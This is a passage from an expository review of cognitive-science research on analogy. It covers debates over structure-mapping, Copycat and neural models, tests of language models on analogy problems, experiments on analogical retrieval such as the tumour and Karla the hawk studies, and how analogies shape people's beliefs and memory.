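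The table suggests another explanation. Two of the four pairings match two relations each, so a program like SME would build both and rate them equally on these facts. A student who then picked the one that fitted the assigned theme would give the observed answer, with the goal acting only after alignment. Spellman and Holyoak accept that some combination of steps before and after alignment could produce their results, but they argue that a single mechanism, stronger when people write an episode and weaker when they pair characters, is simpler. However, they chose those two strengths when they simulated an earlier version of the experiment.

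The experiments show that a person's goal changes the correspondences they report, but not when in the process it has this effect. The two sides have also moved closer, since a 1990 variant of SME and Gentner's description of the evaluation stage both take goals into account. On either side's account, two people who know the same things about language models could draw different conclusions about their own minds if they make the comparison for different reasons.

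### Who describes the situations?

In 1992 the philosopher David Chalmers, with Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter, argued that programs like SME leave out the hardest part of analogy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can describe any situation in many ways, and the useful description depends on the context.
2. SME starts from short descriptions that its users have prepared, with the relevant facts already selected.
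3. Once both descriptions use the same relations, finding the match is comparatively easy.
4. People revise their description of one situation in the light of the other, so describing and matching cannot be separated.

The atom and the solar system illustrate the second and third steps. A physicist had to discover that electrons and planets could both be described with the relation REVOLVES-AROUND, whereas SME receives this fact as input. Similarly, someone who already describes speaking as "producing the next likely word" has done most of the matching before comparing human speakers with language models.

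Chalmers and his colleagues predicted that hand-coded descriptions would "in the long run prove to be a dead end". They preferred to see analogy as high-level perception, the process by which people make sense of raw information in terms of concepts. Their model was Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. The rule "replace the last letter with d" gives ijd, but few people find this answer as good.

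Other strings require people to reinterpret the rule. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, calls this conceptual slippage, in which the situation leads people to replace one concept with a related one.

| String to change | Answer | What slips |
|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl | Nothing |
| iijjkk | iijjll | "Letter" becomes "group of letters" |
| kji | lji | "Rightmost" becomes "leftmost" |
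| mrrjjj | mrrjjjj | "Next in the alphabet" becomes "next in length" |

The last answer in the table depends on noticing that the groups m, rr and jjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3. Most people answer mrrkkk instead. The string xyz is harder because no letter follows z. Many people say xya, but Copycat's alphabet does not wrap around, so the program has to find another answer. It can match abc, at the beginning of the alphabet, with xyz, at the end. If *a* corresponds to z, then "first" becomes "last", "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" and "next" becomes "previous". The rule becomes to replace the leftmost letter with the one before it, which gives wyz.

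Copycat does this with many small pieces of code that run in a partly random order. Some detect that one letter follows another, some group letters together, and others propose correspondences or remove earlier ones. A network of concepts determines which slippages are likely. Choices become less random as a coherent interpretation forms, and an impasse can make them more random again. The program therefore builds its description of a string while comparing it with others.

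Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, accept that describing and matching affect each other but deny that this makes them inseparable. The heart and lungs also depend on each other, but physiologists still learn a great deal by studying them separately. As an example of the interaction, they cite an ambiguous hand-like drawing that people describe as having three prongs when they compare it with a three-pronged shape and four when they compare it with a four-pronged one. A first rough match could suggest what to look for, and a second look could supply a better description for the next match. Nobody sees six prongs, so comparison can change perception only within limits.

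PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME to learn physics, is a working example of such a cycle. Falkenhainer gave it the temperature changes that follow when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. PHINEAS had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored cases and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME aligned pressure with temperature and suggested an analogous flow, which needed a path. The program had stored the facts that a path for liquid is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid around it, so it could treat the contact as the path. It then checked by simulation whether the new theory explained the temperatures. In its demonstration problem, PHINEAS handled 88 relations, compared with 15 in a typical Copycat problem.

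Forbus and colleagues add that Copycat also relies on hand-coding, since its designers decided which concepts can slip into which others, and how easily. Burns (1995), in a review of Hofstadter's *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, makes a similar criticism of the pieces of code that carry out its processing. Copycat does not see letters either, so it could not notice that b looks like an upside-down p. It has no memory for past problems, and its concepts apply only to letter strings. If abc becomes abd, a person can work out that "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should become "Mercury, Venus, Mars". SME could match alphabetical order to order of distance from the sun, but Copycat would need someone to add that link in advance.

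This answer works better against the fourth step of the argument than against the first two. PHINEAS shows that separate processes can alternate, but its designers still supplied the vocabulary of physics. SME's users also have to choose words carefully. SME cannot match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), because the relations differ, until someone rewrites them as GREATER(loudness(Fred), loudness(Gina)) and GREATER(size(Bruno), size(Peewee)).

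Gentner's group thinks people learn to make such rewritings. In a 1990 study by Laura Kotovsky and Gentner, four-year-olds matched patterns such as black–grey–black with big–little–big only at chance. They could see the match after intensive practice with one kind of pattern, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Experience can therefore build a common vocabulary. The theory still lacks a full account of how people find the right description for an unfamiliar case.

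### Are explicit relations necessary?

Structure-mapping treats a relation as a single symbol that either matches another or does not. Human concepts seem more graded, as the example of "bought" and "took" showed. Neural networks handle degrees of similarity naturally, because they represent a concept as a pattern of activity across many units, and similar concepts have overlapping patterns. The objection is that if such networks can draw analogies, a psychological theory doesn't need explicit relations.

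The difficulty is keeping track of who does what. "Ann helps Bob" and "Bob helps Ann" involve the same three concepts, so adding the concepts' patterns together gives the same result for both sentences. A model has to bind each role to its filler, the thing that occupies it. John Hummel and Holyoak, who had proposed a mapping model in *Indirect Analogical Mapping* (1992), offered a solution in 1997 with LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies).

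LISA links a role to its filler by activating their units at the same time. To represent "Ann helps Bob", it activates the units for *helper* and *Ann* together in one burst, then those for *person helped* and *Bob* in the next. "Bob helps Ann" uses the same patterns for the concepts but pairs them differently. *Helper* shares units with *assistant*, so if LISA's memory also contains "Carla assists Dan", the burst for *helper* and *Ann* also activates *assistant* and, with it, *Carla*. LISA records that the units for Ann and Carla tend to be active together, and this record is its mapping. Only a few bursts can stay distinct at once, so the model can process only a few role–filler pairs at a time.

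DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), which Leonidas Doumas and colleagues published in 2008, is also an attempt to explain where relations come from. It begins with objects described only by features. When it compares two large objects, the features they share become more active, and the model can store these as a separate role, *large*. By comparing pairs of objects in which one is larger than the other, it can link two roles into a relation. A role and its filler are active one immediately after the other, which keeps them distinct even when both use the same units.

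Both models replace unanalysed symbols with patterns, but they still depend on structure, because each keeps roles separate from the things that fill them and aligns situations by role. They mainly compete with SME's account of how a brain could carry out a mapping, rather than with structure-mapping theory itself. As Forbus and colleagues present it, the theory specifies what the mapping achieves and why, independently of any particular program.

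### Can language models reason by analogy?

Language models pose a stronger challenge, because nobody builds roles, fillers or a mapping process into them. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or exceeded typical human performance on most of their analogy problems, which included word analogies, letter strings like Copycat's and grids of digits. Its successor, GPT-4, also did well at recognising the same pattern in different stories.

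Martha Lewis and Mitchell, who had helped to build Copycat, then tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on variants unlikely to appear in their training data, such as letter strings based on a shuffled alphabet. People's performance stayed steady, while the models' fell substantially. Gentner takes this as evidence against true analogical reasoning in these models. But the models may instead have failed at something else the altered problems require, such as keeping track of an unusual alphabet.

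Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, wrote new problems in which people and models had to find the relevant description themselves. In one problem, *horse* is paired with four asterisks, *chicken* with two exclamation marks and *ant* with six. The number of symbols gives the number of legs, and an asterisk marks a mammal, so *human* should be paired with two asterisks. Neither SME nor Copycat can attempt such a problem unless someone first supplies the relevant facts.

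The best model did at least as well as people on every version of these problems, and better on the versions people found hardest. On another set of problems, based on relations such as *dog* to *puppy*, the best models also matched human scores, but they were more sensitive than people were to the order of the examples and to the presence of an irrelevant one. So by then the dispute had shifted from whether language models can solve analogies to how they do it and how reliably.

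*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two traditions. Its system uses a language model to split a story into events and describe each one in more general terms. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" is described as a heavy workload, a struggle and part of the main event. A separate component then pairs the events of two stories one to one. On two sets of story problems, the system did as well as or better than language models working alone. Its errors often came from descriptions that were too general or too specific, and from causes that the stories left unstated.

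This partly supports Forbus's position, since one process can write the descriptions and another can align them. It also supports Chalmers and his colleagues on where the difficulty lies. Khojasteh and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models did as well as people on stories that resembled each other on the surface, but often did worse than chance when the stories shared only relations. Developers have since replaced the models in those tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

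Musker and colleagues distinguish explaining how people could do something from explaining how they actually do it. A language model's success at analogy offers the first kind of explanation. If general learning from text can produce analogies, anyone who claims that people need a special built-in mechanism has more to prove. But language models learn from far more words than a child hears, and their different reactions to distracting examples make it unlikely that they work as people do.

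A model that succeeds on analogy tests may still represent relations explicitly, because training may have produced something inside the network that does the same job as roles and fillers. Test scores alone are not enough to tell whether it has. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a model may fail for reasons that have no counterpart in human thought.

### What the rival accounts predict

Experiments can test the differences between the accounts. The multiconstraint theory lets one thing match two others at once, which implies that people should sometimes mix facts from both, but nobody did in Markman's experiments with the college dean. Forbus and colleagues raise a related problem for ACME. When similar objects play different roles, as in the pictures of the robots, ACME blends the match by appearance with the match by role, whereas people see both matches but don't combine them.

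The perception view predicts that a person's description of a source will change with the target, as the reported number of prongs did. Forbus's cycle of matching and redescribing predicts the same, so the result with the drawing fits both views. A better test would be whether people can align two situations that they have learned to describe separately, with no chance to revise either description. Success would count against the claim that describing situations and aligning them are inseparable.

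LISA predicts that a mapping depends on which facts a person considers together, because working memory holds only a few at once. Two people with the same knowledge could align the same situations differently if they considered the facts in different orders. The original SME compares all the facts at once, so it predicts no such effect.

Most researchers now accept much of the original theory. According to Gentner, researchers generally agree that people align similar relations and pair objects by their roles. Holyoak and Thagard's theory includes structural consistency as one of its constraints, and Spellman and Holyoak write that Holyoak never meant goals to replace it. Both sides also distinguish between retrieval, mapping and evaluation. They still disagree about whether one general process serves every kind of analogy. Lee and Holyoak have argued that analogies about causes need their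 own processes.

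## When people think of a useful source

Almost every experiment described so far gave people both situations and asked about the pair, without testing retrieval, the stage at which a source comes to mind. Psychologists have found that the kind of similarity that matters for retrieving a source is different from the kind that matters for drawing a sound inference from it.

### The fortress and the tumour

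The best-known experiments on this begin with a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would affect neither. A good answer, which few people think of unaided, is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they add up only where they meet.

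Gick and Holyoak (*Analogical Problem Solving*, 1980) gave people a military story with the same solution. A dictator rules from a fortress in the middle of a country, with many roads leading to it. He has mined the roads so that small groups can cross safely but a large force would set off the mines. A general who needs his whole army to take the fortress divides the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all arrive together.

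In one experiment, students read the story, could look back at it, and knew that it might help with the tumour. Of these, 76% suggested converging rays, compared with 8% of students who read no story. So most people could map the story onto the tumour problem once they knew to try.

Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would notice the analogy themselves. They had 27 students memorise three stories, including the one about the general, for what looked like a memory test. The students then worked on the tumour problem. Twelve of them were told in writing that one of the earlier stories might contain a hint, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 who were not told this found it. Two of those three gave an incomplete version and said they hadn't considered using the stories. The two groups had remembered the general's story similarly well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its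 43 statements.

In another experiment, 37 students memorised only the general's story. The table puts the results together.

| What people had read | Suggested converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% |
| Three stories, no hint | 20% |
| Three stories, with a hint | 92% |
| The general's story alone, before a hint | 43% |
| The same people, after a hint | 76% |

The 43% includes two students who solved the problem before they saw the story. The groups were small, but later experiments found the same pattern. Across the 1980 experiments and a second set from 1983, about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, about 30% with a story, and roughly another 50% after a hint (Pedone, 2001). Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that a hint helped.

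The general is protecting his own troops, whereas the doctor is protecting the tissue around the target. Mark Keane ran a version designed to deal with this mismatch and got much the same result, so it probably doesn't explain the failures. Gick and Holyoak suggest that people may fail because memorising a story for its wording leads them to store it in too much detail, as a story about roads and mines and not about splitting a force.

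### Karla the hawk

Keane also compared the story about the general with one about a surgeon. People who had read the surgeon story were much more likely to think of it when they met the tumour problem, but people could apply either story equally well once they had it in mind. This suggests that a similar setting helps people think of a source but doesn't help them much in using it.

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested this on a larger scale. In one of their stories, a hunter shoots at an old hawk called Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla offers him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. A week after reading this and 31 other stories, people read new ones and wrote down any old story that came to mind. Each new story resembled an old one in a particular way:

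- **Literal similarity:** an eagle gives tail feathers to a sportsman who has shot at her and missed, and he promises to leave eagles alone.
- **Analogy:** a country survives a badly aimed missile attack and offers to sell the attacker its advanced computers. The attacker promises not to attack again.
- **Surface match:** an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise, but he shoots her anyway, and she sees her own feathers on the bolt.
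- **Events only:** a country sells computers to its neighbour in return for a promise, and the neighbour attacks it with missiles that the computers guide.

All four share individual events with Karla's story, such as an attack and a gift or sale. Only the literal match and the analogy share its plot, in which the failed attack leads to the offer and the offer leads to the promise. Thirty-six students did the recall task. Another twenty people rated how sound each match was, meaning how well they could predict one story from the other, and a third group rated similarity, both on scales from 1 to 5.

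| New story | Similar characters | Same plot | Old story recalled | Soundness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Yes | Yes | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Analogy | No | Yes | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Surface match | Yes | No | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Events only | No | No | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Similar characters raised recall by more than forty percentage points but made little difference to soundness, while a shared plot raised soundness but made little difference to recall. Across the 80 pairs of stories, the correlation between soundness and recall was 0.008, essentially zero. People also didn't simply recall whatever was most similar overall, since they rated the analogies as more similar than the surface matches but recalled them far less.

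In a third experiment, Gentner and her co-workers tested whether the surface stories had worked because familiar characters suggest a familiar plot, leading readers to supply the missing relations themselves. They wrote stories that shared the characters and almost nothing else. These prompted recall 17% of the time, against 7% for analogies. The difference is small, but it goes against the idea that an inferred plot explained the recall. Surface matches that also shared events prompted recall 52% of the time, so characters alone do not explain the effect either.

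The other objection was that people might never have stored the plots. In a fourth experiment, 27 students read the same stories and a week later chose which of two new stories better matched an old one. When both new stories had characters similar to the old one's, students picked the one with the right plot 82% of the time, so they must have remembered the plots. When neither had similar characters, they were right only 55% of the time, close to guessing, apparently because nothing reminded them of the original.

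It is less clear how much a shared plot helps people recall a story. In the first experiment, 30 students at MIT recalled 44% of the old stories when the new ones were analogies and 25% when the new ones shared only events. This advantage disappeared in the later experiments. Using variants of the tumour problem, Holyoak and Kyunghee Koh found in 1987 that surface and structural similarity influenced recall about equally. Wharton, Holyoak and Lange (1996) wrote that researchers had not agreed on whether people's memory is sensitive to remote analogies at all.

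### A quick search, then a careful one

Memory often misses the source that people themselves would judge best. Gentner's group suggests this happens because aligning two situations by their relations takes too much work to do for everything a person has ever learned. Their model, MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen"), therefore searches memory in two stages.

In the first stage, each stored situation has a simple list of how many times each predicate occurs in its description, including attributes, relations and connectives such as CAUSE. If the current situation uses predicate *i* a total of pᵢ times, and a stored one uses it mᵢ times, their score is

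p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

The program keeps the stored situation with the highest score and any others that score within 10% of it. In the second stage, the Structure-Mapping Engine aligns these few candidates with the current situation and rejects poor matches.

The first stage ignores who did what to whom, so "Helen attracted Jeff" and "Jeff attracted Helen" get identical lists. People also seem to miss this difference at first. Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon found that people needed about 700 milliseconds to tell that they had read one of these sentences and not the other, but less time to reject a sentence made of entirely new words. In the model, a careful second stage can reject a bad candidate, but it can't recover a good one that the first stage missed.

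Gentner and colleagues gave the program descriptions of nine of their twenty sets of stories. It retrieved the four kinds of match in the same order as people did, starting with literal similarity, then surface matches, analogies, and stories that shared only events. They had written the descriptions by hand, so the criticism of ready-made representations applies here too. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) add that most remindings are neither clever nor misleading, as when one bicycle reminds people of another. In everyday life, things that look alike often work alike, so searching by appearance is a reasonable shortcut.

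### Are laboratory stories a fair test?

Scientists and politicians, however, often use distant analogies. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar argued in 2000 that laboratory studies had underestimated people's ability to do this. When they asked people to produce their own analogies to argue a case, most of the analogies had little surface similarity to the target and rested on shared relations. When the researchers supplied the sources and tested recall, people mostly recalled sources that were similar on the surface, as in earlier studies. Perhaps people search by structure when the task gives them a reason to and the memories are their own. Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander made a related point, that people normally draw on situations they have lived through with full attention. Reading thirty-two short stories in half an hour does not give people comparable memories.

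This is a serious challenge, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. Someone who produces an analogy may have made it up on the spot instead of remembering it. And nobody knows what else was in the person's memory. If people know thousands of distant cases and only a handful of close ones, most of their analogies could be distant even if each distant case is unlikely to come to mind.

Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, designed an experiment to avoid both problems. They kept the task of arguing a case but used popular films participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant read about a situation analogous to an episode in a film and had to find a persuasive analogy for it. Gentner reports that 70% used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30% still used it when the situation did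 not. A second study with people's autobiographical memories also showed a strong effect of surface similarity. So having a reason to search and a vivid memory doesn't remove the bias toward surface similarity.

Lucas Raynal and colleagues reopened the dispute in 2020. They showed that readers saw some common plot in the original surface matches, since both Karla and the eagle try to prevent an attack by offering what the attacker wants. They then wrote stories without this overlap. In one, a pizza seller gives a new rival generous advice about his dough, and the grateful rival moves his truck elsewhere. Its structural match was about two girls competing for a boy, and its surface match was about two pizza sellers who later switch to selling sausages in German costume. People recalled about 80% of the structural matches, nearly four times the rate for surface matches.

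In *Structural vs. Superficial Similarity During Unprompted Analogical Retrieval*, Minervino and Trench (2022) reply that people in those experiments had only six to eight stories to remember, and so could compare the new one with each in turn. That would make the task a series of comparisons rather than a search of memory. In their own experiment, participants read about geologists who recreate the quakes of one of Saturn's moons in the Arizona desert. An expert warns that the quakes may get out of control, and during her inspection they do. The story has the plot of *Jurassic Park*, but its details, including an earthquake and a rescue firefighter flying a helicopter, are closer to the disaster film *San Andreas*. Participants then said whether any film had come to mind.

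Of the fifty people who knew both films well enough to pass a quiz on their plots, 52% had thought of *San Andreas* and 14% of *Jurassic Park*. The experiment used one target story and one pair of films, so the result depends a good deal on those choices. But a second experiment used widely reported public events instead of films, and *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval* (Minervino and Trench, 2024) again reports an advantage for surface matches with both kinds of material.

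On balance, the evidence supports the original finding for the ordinary case, in which a person has a lifetime of memories to search and doesn't know which ones matter. Raynal's result probably shows what happens when there are few candidates. This would also explain why the hint in the tumour experiments worked so well, since it pointed to three stories at most. Vaguer instructions help less. In *Spontaneous and Voluntary Analogical Retrieval During Problem-Solving and Hypothesis Generation*, Trench, Rivas and colleagues found that telling people to look for analogous situations while they solved a problem did not make them more likely to think of one.

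### What makes relations easier to recall

People who store a situation as a story about roads and mines will recall it when something reminds them of roads and mines. To recall it when they face a problem about a tumour, they need to have stored it in more general terms. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tried several ways of getting people to do this. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people who read a single story rarely used it spontaneously, even when the experimenter stated its principle or drew a diagram of it. Reading two analogous stories worked better.

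The usual explanation is that comparing two cases brings out their common structure, which the learner keeps as a schema, a general pattern without the details of either case. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that the quality of the schema people wrote down in the 1983 experiments predicted whether they solved the tumour problem, with or without a hint. In their own experiments, reading three analogous stories instead of one helped only if people made specific comparisons among them. The benefit can also disappear when the setting changes. Robert Spencer and Robert Weisberg found no spontaneous transfer from two stories when a different experimenter presented the tumour problem, in another typeface and ink.

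Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) judged that comparison had become the best-established way of getting people to transfer relations. In 1999, Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Gentner had tested it with management students learning to negotiate. Students who compared two cases were more likely to use the strategy the cases illustrated in a later negotiation than students who studied the same cases separately. The 2009 paper extends this result to memories stored before the comparison, so comparing two examples can help someone recall an old experience with the same structure.

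The evidence on classroom learning is broader. A 2013 meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined many experiments on learning from cases, and Gentner cites it as part of the evidence that comparison is an effective way to teach science and mathematics. The meta-analysis bears less directly on recall, because a pupil can do well on a test after comparing two worked examples without having had to think of a remote source unprompted.

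Words for relations help as well. Anja Jamrozik and Gentner (2020) argued that people describe the relations in a situation differently from one context to the next, but describe objects such as hawks consistently. A label such as "positive feedback" gives the same description to a microphone that howls beside its own loudspeaker and to melting ice that speeds up the warming that melted it. They found that such labels made people more likely to recall situations by their relations, whether people saw the label when they first read about a situation or when they later tried to remember it.

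Learning a field's technical terms may be one reason experts are better at recalling purely relational matches. Scientists have drawn on distant analogies to reach new ideas, even though such remindings are rare in the laboratory (Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues, 2021). But experts are still reminded of problems that are only superficially similar. In 1988 Laura Novick gave experts and novices in mathematics a set of problems to study and then a new one. One of the earlier problems looked like the new one but needed a different method, and another looked different but needed the same method. Both groups often thought first of the problem that looked similar. The experts were quicker to see that its method did not fit, while novices tended to carry on with it.

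Brian Ross found a similar drawback among students of probability. He taught them six principles, each through a story, such as one about a drunk and his keys. Students did better on a test problem with a story like the one used to teach the right principle than on a problem with an unrelated story, but they did worse when the story resembled the one used to teach a wrong principle.

### A source that is always in view

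Most of this research concerns sources that people have trouble thinking of. Some sources are easy to think of because people deal with them every day and they visibly resemble the target. Language models are now such a source for anyone who chats with them and then wonders about human speech.

Familiarity with a source does not guarantee that people will notice its connection to a problem. In one of the 1980 experiments, 20 students worked on the tumour problem for ten minutes, read and memorised the general's story, and then returned to the problem. Although they had just memorised the story, only 35% then found the solution, no more than among students who had read the story first. Christensen and Schunn (2005) are more optimistic about chance encounters, having found that people solved problems they had been stuck on after later coming across an analogous cue. Someone who uses a source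 daily will have many such encounters, and the more the source looks like the target, the more likely each one is to remind them of it. Public discussion that explicitly compares the two then serves the same purpose as the hint.

Whether such a source is useful depends almost entirely on how well people evaluate it, and how easily it came to mind doesn't show whether it is sound. Gentner's participants could tell sound analogies from unsound ones when they were shown two short stories and asked. People who know less about the subject do worse. Stephen Reed found in 1987 that students judging mathematics problems sometimes rated a problem that only looked similar as more useful than one with the same structure. Keane's explanation is that people may lack the knowledge to recognise a good analogy, and they presumably fail to recognise poor ones for the same reason.

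A source that has already come to mind can also lead people to propose fewer other ideas. In the 1980 experiment in which 76% of students used the general's story, they proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions to the tumour problem, against 2.12 among students who had read no story. Only 2% of them suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 28% of the others. Some may have stopped once they had a good answer. In another experiment, though, students first devised their own plans for the general. Of those who thought of sending small groups down a single road one after another, 42% then suggested spreading the rays over time, against 14% of the rest. Spreading the rays over time cannot work, because weak rays given repeatedly along one path affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including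 ones the students would reject, so they could not tell how many thought it would work.

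## How an analogy changes what people believe about the target

People ought to check a candidate inference against what they know about the target, but often they don't. Someone who pictures electricity as water may reason about circuits as if they were plumbing, and may later be unable to say which of their ideas about electricity came from the analogy.

### Two pictures of an electric current

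People who say that current "flows" might work out how a circuit behaves in some other way and only borrow words from plumbing to describe the answer. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, tested whether the analogy itself produces people's answers. They used simple circuit problems that nobody could solve just by repeating the vocabulary of water.

A battery drives current around a circuit, and a resistor hinders the current. If the battery supplies a voltage V (roughly, how hard it pushes) and the resistor has a resistance R, the current is V/R. A second, identical battery or resistor can go in series with the first, one after the other, or in parallel, side by side.

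| What the circuit contains | Current | Compared with one battery and one resistor |
|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | 2V/R | Twice as much |
| Two batteries in parallel | V/R | The same |
| Two resistors in series | V/2R | Half as much |
| Two resistors in parallel | V/R + V/R | Twice as much |

Beginners tend to think that adding batteries increases the current and adding resistors reduces it. This is right when the batteries or resistors are in series and wrong when they are in parallel, so questions about parallel circuits test whether someone has a better understanding.

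The water analogy gives people a better idea of how batteries work. If a reservoir stands for the battery, the pressure at its outlet depends on the height of the water. Stacking one reservoir on top of another doubles the height and so doubles the flow. Two reservoirs side by side have the same height as one, so the flow stays the same, although the water lasts longer. The analogy is less helpful with resistors, which correspond to narrow stretches of pipe. People think of these as obstacles and conclude that two obstacles must let less water through than one, however the pipes are arranged.

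People also spontaneously picture electric current as a crowd moving along a passage, with resistors as gates. Two gates in a row slow the crowd down, while two side by side let twice as many people through. But a crowd has no obvious counterpart to a battery, so it is hard to see from this analogy why two batteries in parallel push no harder than one.

One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed thought of electric current as flowing water and predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the person quickly saw that two gates would let twice as many people through and gave the right answer.

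In their first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics compared each of the four circuits with the simple one, then reported how they had been thinking about electricity. Only 15 had used one picture throughout and met the other requirements. The seven who thought of a flowing fluid did better on batteries than on resistors, and the eight who thought of moving objects did better on resistors. The difference was statistically significant, but these students had chosen their own pictures and reported them only after answering. Perhaps people who already understood resistors found it more natural to think of moving objects.

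The second experiment therefore assigned analogies to eighteen students, who read a one-page explanation of electricity. Some learned that a battery is like a reservoir, some that it is like a pump, and others that current is like a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. As predicted, the mouse analogy helped with parallel resistors. Students who learned it judged 93% of the time that the current would be at least as great as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined.

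Gentner and Gentner's prediction about batteries failed. Students given the reservoir analogy were right 40% of the time about whether two parallel batteries give the same voltage as one, and those given the mice analogy were right 64% of the time, but the difference was not significant. When the students marked their answers on scales instead, the mice group did significantly better than both water groups, the opposite of the prediction.

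They then tested what the students knew about water. Students taught with the reservoir analogy answered only 35% of the questions about its rate of flow correctly. Many people apparently believe that water flows strongly at first, weakens as it travels, and drops sharply at a narrow point, when in fact the rate of flow is the same all along the pipe. They believe the same about electric current. Gentner and Gentner conclude that people can carry over only what they believe about the source, including their mistakes. The matching mistakes might instead come from a vague idea of "strength running out" that people apply to anything that moves, without having learned about one domain from the other.

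The second experiment had only five to seven people per group, so it provides limited evidence. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the choice of source affects which conclusions people reach, and that people who choose the crowd analogy answer better about resistors but get less help with batteries. A person who had learned only one of the analogies could not have noticed this.

### Statements that people wrongly remember reading

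The students who reasoned about circuits knew which analogy they were using. People may also keep a conclusion they drew from an analogy but forget where it came from, which would be more worrying.

Kevin Dunbar watched researchers in scientific laboratories use analogies on the way to a discovery. When he interviewed them some time later, they remembered the discovery but often not the analogies. Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, tried to reproduce this with political arguments. Their students read about legalising marijuana or about spending public money on sports stadiums. For half of them, the text ended with a passage introduced as a comparison. The marijuana text described the period when alcohol was illegal, and the stadium text described people who had overcharged for generators during an ice storm in Quebec. The comparison gave only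 facts about the source. For example, it mentioned that criminal organisations had taken over the supply of alcohol but left readers to draw the parallel with marijuana.

A week later, the students wrote down everything they could remember of the text. Among those who had read a three-page version with the comparison, 75% included at least one statement about the target that the text suggested only through the comparison. Among those who had read the same three pages without it, 25% did so, presumably because some of these ideas were already familiar. Only 17% of the first group mentioned the comparison itself.

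With a one-paragraph text, however, most students (64%) remembered the comparison, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to add its conclusions to their account. Blanchette and Dunbar suggest that people need enough information about the target to draw the inference. Alternatively, the comparison may have been easier to remember as a separate item because it made up much more of the short text. With about a dozen people in each group, the study is too small to distinguish these explanations.

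In 2002, Blanchette and Dunbar turned to recognition, which is easier to measure. In *Representational Change and Analogy*, they again had people read about a target and then a possible source. Later, participants saw a list of sentences and judged which ones they had read. Some sentences came from the text, some were new, and some were conclusions of the analogy that the text had not stated. On average, people who had read about the source wrongly judged that they had read between 44% and 67% of these conclusions. This time the length of the text made no difference, and neither did the issue or the surface similarity between source and target.

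In one of the four experiments, Blanchette and Dunbar also measured reading times. People who had already read about the target spent longer on the sentences about the source that could yield conclusions. This fits the idea that they drew the conclusions while reading, not during the test.

### Does it help to disagree?

The 1999 study found no sign that the students' opinions on marijuana or stadiums affected what they misremembered, but the students had no strong reason to resist the conclusions. For a 2005 study, David Perrott, Gentner and Galen Bodenhausen chose a subject on which people do have strong feelings, the social acceptance of gay people. Their students had filled in a 15-item questionnaire about their feelings toward gay people some time earlier, and the answers ranged from very negative to very positive.

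In the first study, 77 students read a passage giving arguments on both sides. For half of them, the passage ended with a paragraph saying that people once suspected left-handers of being evil and forced them to write with the right hand, and that left-handedness is a natural part of human variation. After 15 minutes on another task, the students marked which sentences on a list they had read. Four of the sentences were statements about left-handed people rewritten to be about gay people, such as one calling sexual orientation a natural part of biological variation.

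Students who had read about left-handedness wrongly recognised 35% of these sentences, compared with 15% for the other students. The groups did equally well on every other kind of sentence, so the analogy had not simply made people careless.

The rewritten sentences closely resembled the ones about left-handed people, so the students might merely have found the wording familiar. To test this, the researchers ran a second study with 44 students and added sentences with nearly the same wording but the opposite meaning, such as one saying that people have considerable control over their sexual orientation. Students who had read the analogy wrongly recognised 39% of the conclusions that followed from it and only 9% of the reversed ones. Students who had not read it wrongly recognised 23% and 10%.

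In the first study, people with negative attitudes made the mistake as often as people with positive ones. They judged the analogy less sound, but how sound they thought it was didn't predict their errors either. Perrott and colleagues summed this up as "resistance is futile".

This claim is stronger than their evidence supports. Questionnaire scores were available for only about 30 of the students who had read the analogy, too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship. The students also rejected about two-thirds of the conclusions, so the effect was far from inevitable. Remembering that a text contained a sentence is different from agreeing with it, and the researchers left open whether the students' opinions had changed.

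### Analogies that nobody points out

In all these experiments, the text stated that the two situations were comparable. Samuel Day and Gentner left out that statement in a set of experiments published in 2007. They gave 20 students nine short stories to read and remember, two of which resembled earlier stories in the set.
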